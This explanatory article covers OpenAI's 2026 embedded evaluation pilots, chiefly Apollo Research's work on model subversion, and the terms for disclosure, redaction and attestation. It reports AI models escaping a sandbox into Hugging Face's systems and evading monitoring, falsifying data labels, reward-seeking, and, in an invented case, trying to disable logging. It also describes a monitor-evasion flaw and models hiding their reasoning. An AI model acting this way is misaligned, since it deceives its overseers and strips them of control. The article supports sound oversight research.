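# Public reports and disclosure of limits in OpenAI's embedded evaluations

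## How outside evaluators came to work inside OpenAI

In an embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems, to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this an "embedded assessment". On 16 November 2026 it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's staff will look for signs that OpenAI's models work against their developers. Apollo has committed to two public reports and secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". No report from the pilots had appeared by 6 December 2026.

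### What evaluators test

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Evaluators give the model tasks, or place it in a situation they have constructed, and record what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find a security flaw in software. Others test alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. For example, evaluators might give the model an assignment with an easy way to cheat and count how often it cheats.

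A model changes throughout its development, so it matters which version the evaluators receive. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A stage of this training is called a reinforcement learning run. An evaluator with checkpoints from the start, middle and end of a run can see whether a bad habit grew during training, while an evaluator with only the last checkpoint may detect the habit but has little evidence of how it arose.

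Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, can help an evaluator tell a mistake from a deliberate wrong answer, since the two may look identical in the final output.

Apollo Research focuses on scheming. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because people have used "scheming" to mean different things, Apollo works with the narrower idea of subversion, which means a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. For example, it would be subversion if a model deliberately left a gap in monitoring software it was helping to write.

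Subversion is hard to test for because a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that a model capable of deception could look harmless in every evaluation and act otherwise in use. In joint work with Apollo, OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Reasoning about the situation around a task, which includes evaluation awareness, increased during reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models, although that training aimed at capabilities.

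### Testing before release

Outside groups tested OpenAI's models before the pilots began. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. The company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the US and British government AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo among the testers of o3. According to those answers, the testers received some early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and OpenAI reported on their findings, "where possible and relevant", in the system card, which it publishes about a model's testing and safety.

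Outside evaluators mostly did this work remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as testing checkpoints through an API, which lets evaluators send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Testers who work this way learn about the model but very little about the company around it, such as which employees and programs use the model, what permissions it has, who watches it, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

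### The case for embedded evaluation

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, which Apollo Research posted on 29 September 2026, explains why this is not enough. Apollo wrote that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. The o3 example shows that testing was sometimes a little broader. Apollo listed three main objections, which it credited to earlier critics.

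Testing a model just before its release is too late to prevent harm it might do while the company is using it internally. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, often long before the public can use them. Apollo Research argued in its work on the governance of internal use that these models may have permission to modify code and execute commands, and that a company may put them to work before anyone has fully assessed them. A misaligned model with this access might copy itself outside the company's control or tamper with the training of its successor.

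Apollo also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A flaw that METR found at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude, illustrates this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. By changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, a user or agent could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would be much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is hard to see how anyone could have found it by sending questions to a model.

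The remaining objection is evaluation awareness. Working inside the company helps less directly here, because a model can recognise a test wherever the evaluator is based. However, an evaluator inside may be able to compare records of the model's ordinary work with its behaviour in tests. An evaluator with access to training records can also check whether the model mentioned being tested more often as training progressed.

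Apollo's remedy was "employee-equivalent access", a phrase that doesn't specify which employees' access evaluators should have. Charnock and colleagues suggest access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. It would cover infrastructure (internal models, training environments, monitoring systems), people (interviews, meetings, messaging channels) and documents (test results, agent logs, incident reports). They note that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for instance, get a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems.

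There are reasons for a company to hesitate, and Charnock and colleagues discuss several:

- Evaluators on site may overhear or see trade secrets that have nothing to do with their task. Companies can limit this with supervision, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.
- Evaluators may uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging, and a court could force disclosure of what they wrote. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded evaluation remains voluntary, companies that invite evaluators in bear this risk and companies that refuse avoid it.
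- The work takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. It also draws on a small pool of qualified evaluators, who must put other testing aside.

They think careful terms can contain the first of these problems, but developers will largely have to accept the second, since an assessment that could never turn up bad news would provide no assurance. That seems right, and it explains why the rules for publication matter so much.

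Apollo has a stake in this debate. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). But the METR case independently supports Apollo's point about procedures, and Apollo did not present access as sufficient. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day after the September post, warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

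### From the Hugging Face incident to the November agreements

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development as a result.

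Apollo considered this the clearest example of what final-checkpoint testing cannot catch, because the failure arose much earlier in development. It also brought METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on site at OpenAI for six days in July and August to study how the agents had behaved. Their inquiry was narrow, and neither group had a continuing role.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something more lasting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he regarded as key to verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

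Ten days later OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company named four areas for them to work on and seven principles to follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before they publish.

At the end of the month, after a meeting with President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the US government called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which commentators usually call the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. It is not specific about outside evaluators, mentioning "broad assessment requirements" and an independent board-level committee to review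 each company's progress reports on its controls. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) classes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

The accord originally contained no dates. In early December the signatories agreed to some, including a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to hire an external auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors, but Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a business interest in the answer.

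OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, between the signing of the accord and the setting of those dates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them and sets out the protocols for their work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Many forms of outside assessment could satisfy the accord's broad requirement, but Altman had promised a particular level of access. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the pilots fell well short of it.

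The assessors differ in kind and in what they will do:

- **Apollo Research** studies scheming and has tested OpenAI's alignment methods before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion in training, evaluations and internal use.
- **METR**, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the evaluation organisation that carried out the Anthropic assessment, and it will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
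- **Transluce** is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. As Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs.

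### Findings, evidence and limits

Meta-transparency concerns the conditions of an evaluation, which are easy to confuse with its results. Suppose Apollo concluded that a training run did not reward subversion. That conclusion would be the finding. The evidence would include which checkpoints the team tested, how many training records it read, how it searched them, and examples of what it saw. The limits would be whatever the team could not examine, such as a part of the run it had no records for or an engineer it could not interview. OpenAI might allow Apollo to publish the finding but ask it to withhold some of the evidence, and Apollo could still tell readers what the limits were.

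People disagree about how much a finding is worth without its evidence. Apollo Research, arguing for outside review of training runs, proposed that a third party could inspect sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more credible while keeping its secrets safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. An accountant can certify a company's books in a few lines because accountants agree on how to check them, but evaluators of scheming have no such agreement yet. Cotra therefore has the better argument for now, because without the evidence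 an outside reader must trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty.

Limits on access matter most when evaluators report finding nothing. "We found no attempts at subversion" would be much stronger evidence if the team had searched every log of a model's internal use than if it had read a small sample chosen by OpenAI. Meta-transparency allows Apollo to say which of these was the case, but readers still won't know what is in the logs Apollo couldn't see.

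## What Apollo has committed to publish

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months, under what it calls "scoped rules of access". The team is entitled to see only what falls within the agreed scope. If the four months began on 16 November 2026, the day of the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. On 5 December, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that the pilot was still in its early stages and that the two organisations were already disputing its scope.

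### The claims and the promised materials

The team will assess four claims. OpenAI's wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, comes to this:

1. Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion, and neither does red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
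4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

OpenAI is responsible for making these claims, and Apollo for verifying or falsifying them. Apollo published an earlier version of the claims in October and argued that a developer must be able to make all four confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

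Two of the claims have become weaker since October. Apollo's earlier claim was that evaluations suggest a model "does not have a propensity for subversion", whereas the pilot covers only whether evaluations elicit subversion. Failure to elicit it does not by itself show that the model lacks the propensity. In the October version, subversive reasoning "would be detected". Now it need only be detectable, and OpenAI's monitors could miss reasoning that anyone reading it would recognise as subversive. Apollo's own announcement also uses the weaker wording, so the change was not simply OpenAI's doing.

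OpenAI said that Apollo would work in two stages and listed what it would provide for the first:

- selected models, both public and unreleased, and selected training checkpoints
- relevant training data and evaluation results
- records of training interventions
- monitoring systems and the behaviours they have flagged
- researchers who can explain the context
- tools and computing power for independent tests

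This list is useful, but the words "selected" and "relevant" matter, because a team that sees only selected checkpoints depends on whoever selected them. The list also omits source code and technical documentation, which OpenAI includes in its general description of what its assessors may receive. It is unclear how far the list applies to the later stage. The division of the reports suggests that Apollo will start with training and then move on to the other three claims, but OpenAI promised monitoring systems and flagged behaviours for the first stage, and these matter most for internal use.

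### Training incentives

Reinforcement learning can encourage unwanted behaviour because it strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose a model has to make a program pass a set of tests, and it edits the tests instead of fixing the program. If the grader only counts passes, the model gets full marks and becomes more likely to edit tests again. This is cheating but not yet subversion, which it would be if the model earned its marks by switching off a monitor.

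To check for this, Apollo would want the tasks, the grader's scoring rules, and a large sample of the model's attempts with their scores. The promised training data should include at least some of this. Searching the attempts for high-scoring subversion is the most direct test of the claim, but it can miss an incentive that the model never discovered during the run.

Checkpoints would let the team trace how a model changed over a training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study included in Apollo Research's online collection of findings, *A Science of Scheming*, used this approach. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Reward-seeking is different from subversion, but a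 model that cares mainly about its grader has a reason to undermine a control whenever that would raise its score.

The intervention records should help to explain changes between checkpoints. Apollo Research uses "training interventions" to mean training designed to prevent scheming, and it has stress-tested some of these interventions with OpenAI. In their 2025 study, the method they tested significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. If subversion fell sharply between two checkpoints in the new pilot, the records might show that OpenAI had added such training in between. Apollo would then have to work out whether the intervention had removed the incentive or only hidden its effects.

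Even with all of this material, a confident "no" would be hard to justify. A model may behave well in training for bad reasons. Apollo reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour. A model that reasons this way could avoid subversion during training to preserve its goals, and its record would look clean. In December, Apollo called for a "science of RL [reinforcement learning] dynamics", which implies that researchers cannot yet reliably predict from a training set-up which traits will emerge.

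### Evaluations and red teaming

The claim about evaluations looks easiest to test, since Apollo has run evaluations on OpenAI's models since 2024. OpenAI's own results would show what the company has already tried. Access to the models, checkpoints and computing power would let Apollo repeat those evaluations and add harder ones.

The difficulty is evaluation awareness, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions nearly doubled, from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

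In September, OpenAI published Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, and Apollo had only three days for the work, with the chain of thought visible for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

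Four months should remove the problem of time. Whether the pilot also reduces the problem of awareness depends on what Apollo can do with the models. In May, Apollo Research asked for the following as a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought
- permission to fine-tune models, meaning to train them a little further
- versions of the models with fewer safety measures
- the models' activations, which are the internal values a model computes as it produces its output

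It also asked companies that can suppress a model's awareness of being tested to give outside evaluators the same ability. OpenAI's list for the pilot includes none of these, though its promise of the "tools and compute needed" for independent testing could cover them. The report ought to state whether it did.

The word "strong" is also hard to interpret, because there is no agreed standard for how strong an evaluation must be. In 2025, Apollo found that its tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict models' results on its tests for scheming itself. In its report, Apollo will need to argue that its tests were good enough to find any subversion. It could do this by training a model to subvert its controls and checking that the tests catch it.

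### Internal use

OpenAI's statement that models "have not attempted" subversion during internal use is a very strong claim, since a single attempt would make it false. The report will have to define its terms so that readers can tell whether the Hugging Face incident counts as subversion and whether an internal test counts as internal use. It will also have to specify which models and months its conclusion covers.

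OpenAI promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. Ideally, Apollo would have complete logs of what the models did, including activity that raised no alarm. Flags are a sensible place to start because staff at a company of OpenAI's size cannot read everything its models produce, and flags identify the small share that may deserve attention. But Apollo cannot infer from the flagged behaviours what the monitors missed.

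A monitor can miss subversion because it never receives the relevant activity, or because it receives the activity and judges it harmless. Apollo Research raised the first possibility in September, when it gave whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments as an example of a risk outside the model. The flaw METR found at Anthropic was of this kind, since it let an agent's traffic escape monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring alone for evaluators to test, starting with coverage. Jotautaitė, who writes for Apollo, notes that companies now rely mainly on AI to monitor their internal agents, and that they build these monitors from their own models. The monitors may therefore share the weaknesses of the models they watch.

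With access to the monitoring systems as well as their output, Apollo could test for both kinds of failure. It could compare a list of internal deployments with those that send data to the monitors, then feed the monitors staged examples of subversion and count how many they flag. OpenAI's list of materials doesn't mention a list of deployments, so the team might have to request one or compile one from conversations with staff.

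Those conversations could also be valuable because an engineer may remember a strange episode that no monitor flagged. However, NPR reports that when an employee who is not whitelisted approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx has a point, because a whitelist works well when evaluators know whom to ask but much less well for problems they have not thought of.

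### Detectable reasoning

The claim about detectability supports the one about internal use. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, flags that showed no subversion would be weak evidence that there was none.

Apollo has to establish that a model's chain of thought reflects the reasoning behind its actions, and that a person or system reading it would recognise subversion. Apollo can use the models and checkpoints to test the first, and the monitoring systems to test the second. To test the first, for instance, the team could set a task that a model can only complete by working around a control, and check whether the plan appears in the chain of thought whenever the model carries it out.

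Reading a model's chain of thought can miss things researchers care about. Apollo Research reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model it tested, sometimes wrote its chain of thought as if for an audience. Asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". A model that knows people are reading can leave things out. Some of what a model registers may also never reach the text. Apollo reports that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. These figures concern awareness of tests, not plans to subvert anything.

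The intervention records could also help Apollo decide whether to rely on a model's written reasoning. If OpenAI had ever penalised the model for suspicious-looking reasoning, the model might have learned to hide such reasoning instead of abandoning it.

### The two reports

Apollo has promised one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. This division is sensible because whether training rewarded subversion concerns how a model was made, while the other three claims concern what the finished or nearly finished model does and whether anyone would notice. On 4 December, after the dispute over scope had become public, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) confirmed that Apollo still planned to publish.

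Each report will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including, most unusually, the questions it could not assess. Without this commitment, an evaluator who had no access to internal deployments could write about something else, and few readers would notice. The four claims are already public, so readers can check each report against them, and Apollo has committed to account for any it could not address.

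*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a way to judge how complete this plan is. Drawing on 28 earlier works about AI evaluations, it proposes that reports give six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they set out to evaluate, their methods, the resources they had access to, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. It also asks for justifications, limitations and assumptions throughout. Apollo's commitment explicitly covers methods and limitations, and its right to describe the conditions of its work should cover scope and access. It is less clear whether Apollo will report on process integrity and review. Readers would want to know, for example, whether OpenAI commented on drafts and whether the conclusions changed afterwards. Apollo's right to describe its conditions seems broad enough to let it disclose this, but it has not specifically promised to.

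### What meta-transparency permits

"Meta-transparency" sounds abstract, but it amounts to a handful of permissions. Apollo may:

- describe the conditions and limitations of its work, such as what access it had
- name the questions it could not assess
- explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and how they affect readers' ability to assess those conclusions
- disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee said, and explain how that limits the conclusions

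The permission concerning redactions covers two kinds of damage. If OpenAI has Apollo remove a table of test results, Apollo's conclusion may be as well supported as before, because Apollo has seen the table, but readers can no longer check the conclusion. In other cases, a redaction may affect the conclusion itself, for instance if the published version has to be vaguer than the one Apollo reached. With both permissions, Apollo can tell readers which of these has happened.

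Apollo Research calls OpenAI's agreement to all this "an essential part" of the pilot. Its September principles, which propose that evaluators test a developer's claims and report in public, help explain why. If the evaluators had too little access and could not say so, their report might give a claim more credibility than the work justified.

The right matters more because Apollo does not regard the pilot as a full embedded evaluation. It titled its announcement "A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations", and according to EconoTimes it had said before the December dispute that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. An evaluator that accepts terms it considers inadequate risks making them look adequate, and being free to describe them publicly is a reasonable protection against that.

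Still, these permissions to speak give Apollo no additional access. It is also unclear how precisely Apollo can describe what it did not see. Readers would learn little from "We lacked access to some internal deployments." They would learn much more if Apollo named the deployments, but a deployment's existence might itself be confidential, and OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information.

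### An invented example

The following case is invented, as are all its numbers. Suppose OpenAI uses a model in twelve internal deployments, and Apollo sees the monitoring flags from five of them. The report could say, "We found no attempts at subversion during internal use." That would be literally true and quite misleading. A better version might read:

> We reviewed all 340 behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged in five of this model's twelve internal deployments during December and January, and judged that none was an attempt at subversion. These five deployments account for about 30% of the model's internal activity. We did not see flags from the other seven, which include agents that can start training runs, and we draw no conclusion about them. We also did not review unflagged activity. The monitors flagged 41 of the 50 staged examples of subversion we gave them. We therefore cannot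 rule out that the model has attempted subversion during internal use.

This version lets readers estimate how likely the monitors were to miss a real attempt. The monitors caught 82% of the staged examples, so if real attempts were equally easy to catch, a single attempt in the five deployments would have an 18% chance of being missed. Three independent attempts would all be missed only about 0.6% of the time (0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18). Finding no attempts would therefore be fairly good evidence against frequent attempts in those deployments, and weaker evidence against a single one.

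Even this estimate may be too generous, because a model trying to avoid detection would probably be harder to catch than a staged example. Its attempts would also not be independent, since a trick that evaded the monitors once could work again. The arithmetic does not apply to the seven deployments that Apollo did not see. Those include the agents that can start training runs, where subversion could do the most harm.

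If OpenAI asked Apollo to remove the number of deployments, their share of the model's activity and the description of the seven Apollo did not see, Apollo could still write: "At OpenAI's request, we have removed details of the deployments we did not see. Our conclusion is unchanged, but readers cannot judge how much of the model's internal use it covers."

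## What OpenAI may remove or withhold

OpenAI can affect Apollo's reports at several points before publication. It approves the employees who may talk freely with the evaluators and chooses whether to confirm what those employees said. It also reviews each report and may ask Apollo to remove confidential information. Apollo can tell readers about some of these decisions and probably has a way to contest them.

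### Redactions

Mowshowitz reproduces the terms that Apollo posted on X. They allow OpenAI to request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

OpenAI therefore cannot have a result redacted just because it is bad. For example, if Apollo found that a model had switched off a monitor, OpenAI could not have the sentence reporting this removed just to avoid embarrassment.

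The word "simply" leaves a gap, though, because much of what would embarrass OpenAI is also confidential. The evidence about the monitor might be a log from an unreleased model, and it might show how OpenAI's monitoring works. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it for that reason, even if it had other motives too. The rule can't prevent mixed motives, but it does require OpenAI to give a reason that Apollo can examine. If OpenAI objected to a log that supported a bad finding but allowed a similar log that supported a good one, Apollo would have grounds to complain.

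A conclusion can also contain confidential information. Naming an unreleased model would disclose that it exists, but Apollo could write "an unreleased model" and lose very little. The problem is harder when the finding itself is confidential. If Apollo learned that a whole class of agents ran without monitoring, OpenAI might argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing this would show attackers which agents to target. The posted terms don't settle such a case.

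### Who decides what is confidential

Much depends on how the contract defines the word. The contracts for the pilots may differ from OpenAI's earlier ones, but the earlier ones show how broad a definition can be. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside groups that tested models before release. One of them defined confidential information as:

- any information about OpenAI that the tester received or had access to through the work, including information about its business, products, technology and research
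- the tester's own work product
- the terms of the agreement

There were exceptions for information that was already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester properly obtained from someone else. Another excerpt added the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester discovered by using them. It also required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

Under this definition, almost everything an embedded evaluator saw and the evaluator's own conclusions would be confidential. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so a tester could not describe the restrictions without permission. Apollo's meta-transparency rights let it describe its restrictions without permission.

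Apollo's posted terms also look better because they mention review only for confidentiality. OpenAI used to review publications for factual accuracy too, which gave it an opening to dispute findings it disliked. OpenAI may still point out mistakes, and Apollo would presumably want it to.

If the new contract keeps the old definition, however, the ban on removing unfavourable findings would restrict OpenAI much less, because the company could nearly always justify a redaction on confidentiality grounds. Readers would learn more from the definition than from the ban, and Apollo's right to describe its conditions should allow it to publish the definition.

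It is also unclear how binding a "request" is. The word normally implies that Apollo could refuse. But NPR, citing the company, reports that assessors will be able to publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, which suggests that OpenAI makes the redactions itself. Transluce, whose agreement also lets OpenAI "request" redactions, warns that this could limit how much of its evidence it can share. It would have little reason to worry if it could refuse. The most likely reading is that OpenAI initially decides what is confidential, and an evaluator who disagrees has to accept the decision or start a dispute.

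Redactions may not be permanent. Under one of the 2025 excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ended two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets. If Apollo's contract has a similar clause, some of what it sees during the pilot could become public from late 2028. That would help researchers who want to check Apollo's work, but it would be too late to affect decisions about the models.

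The same excerpt let testers disclose what a law or court order required, provided they tried to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Evidence that Apollo leaves out of a public report could therefore still reach a regulator. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company's governance, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI in October 2026, and California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident.

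### Approved and unapproved conversations

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because documents and logs seldom record why somebody made a decision. OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved in advance for substantive conversations with Apollo.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list tells an evaluator, "You should look at how we score the coding tasks." Under the terms NPR describes, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, even though the engineer started it.

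OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for this. Engineers know about products and research that have nothing to do with subversion, and OpenAI can brief approved employees on what is in scope. A list also helps evaluators who are new to a large company find the right people.

Having to notify the company discourages conversations that an employee would have only in confidence. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning must tell the company that they want to talk to the evaluators before they can explain why. Many people would decide not to bother. The effect would depend a great deal on whom the evaluator has to tell, since a small team that handles relations with assessors would be much less intimidating than the engineer's own manager.

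### Attestation

Apollo may publish what it learns from talking with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that there is a process for getting such attestations about things assessors have learned informally.

There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because employees can misremember things, repeat rumours or describe systems that have since changed. Even without one, a careful evaluator would want to confirm a remark before publishing it. An attestation also carries more weight than the remark because the company has committed itself to it.

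OpenAI decides whether to attest. Apollo's posted terms limit the grounds on which OpenAI may request a redaction, but not the grounds on which it may decline to attest. OpenAI could decline because the employee was wrong, its lawyers were nervous, or the information looked bad. Where Apollo has no other evidence, this amounts to a veto over what an employee told Apollo.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only three people knew about a problem, OpenAI could probably guess which of them told Apollo. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for independent evidence before it asks, or by asking about several matters at once.

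Independent proof is more valuable than OpenAI's confirmation because OpenAI may be unwilling to confirm a claim. The rule restricts what Apollo may publish, but the team can still use an unconfirmed remark to decide where to look. If an engineer describes a problem in a system outside the agreed scope, however, Apollo may not have the access it needs to prove the problem exists.

Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest to an employee's statement. A refusal shows that an employee said something Apollo considered worth confirming and that OpenAI would not attest to it. It doesn't show that the employee was right, since OpenAI ought to decline when a statement is false.

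### An invented case

In this invented example, an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor received no data for nine days in January from a group of agents that can start training runs. If true, this weakens OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because the monitor could not have flagged an attempt by those agents.

If the engineer is on the whitelist, the evaluators can ask which agents the gap affected, who noticed it and how it ended. If not, they have to involve OpenAI after the first sentence or so. They can continue if OpenAI approves the conversation. If OpenAI refuses, or the engineer decides not to continue, the evaluators have only a hint, which they can follow up in whatever monitoring records they already have.

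Suppose the engineer does give a full account. What Apollo can publish depends on what happens next:

| What happens | What Apollo could write |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the gap. | "OpenAI has confirmed that a monitor received no data from some of its agents for nine days in January." |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. | "We examined the monitoring records and found no data from some agents for nine days in January." |
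| OpenAI declines, and Apollo has no records for these agents. | "OpenAI declined to attest to information from an employee about monitoring. We could not check it, so we have less confidence in our conclusion about internal use." |

Apollo and OpenAI might argue even about the last of these. Without the words "about monitoring," the sentence would tell readers very little about what the employee said.

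Now suppose that Apollo found the gap in the records and also obtained logs of what the agents did. The draft report reads:

> Between 12 and 20 January, the Lantern monitor received no data from 60 agents that can start training runs. The agents completed 14,000 sessions in that time. We reviewed 200 of these, chosen at random, and found one attempt to disable a logging tool.

OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the monitor's name, the number of agents and the number of sessions, because competitors could use them to learn how OpenAI runs its research. Removing the name does no harm, but without the number of sessions, readers can't estimate the total number of attempts. One attempt in 200 sessions is a rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 70 attempts in 14,000 sessions. An estimate from a single case is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 attempts to nearly 400, but it would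 still be useful to know that the total could be in the hundreds.

After the redactions, Apollo could publish this:

> For nine days in January, a monitor received no data from some agents that can start training runs. We reviewed a random sample of 200 of their sessions and found one attempt to disable a logging tool. At OpenAI's request, we have removed the total number of sessions. Our finding is unchanged, but readers cannot estimate how many other attempts there may have been.

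OpenAI might also want the attempt removed from the report. It could not object merely because the attempt looked bad, but it could argue that the description would teach people how to evade its logging. Apollo might offer to write "one attempt to interfere with oversight" instead. If OpenAI rejected that too, they would have a dispute.

### Review and disclosure periods

After Apollo finishes a report, publication can be delayed while OpenAI reads the draft and identifies confidential information. OpenAI may also need time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it, a practice called responsible disclosure that comes from software security. In the invented case, a delay would make sense if the monitor was still receiving no data.

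OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include "publication and responsible disclosure periods", and the principles for assessors that Constantin reported in September already included time to fix problems. Transluce confirms that OpenAI will receive its report before release. But neither Transluce's announcement nor the terms Apollo posted on X give a number of days, so readers cannot tell from them when to expect a report.

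A long delay could leave a report partly out of date. Suppose OpenAI had 30 days for review and 90 days for repairs, a common allowance for repairs in software security. A report that Apollo finished on 16 March 2027, four months after the announcement, could come out in mid-June if the two periods ran at the same time, or in mid-July if they ran one after the other. By then OpenAI might have replaced some of the models in the report.

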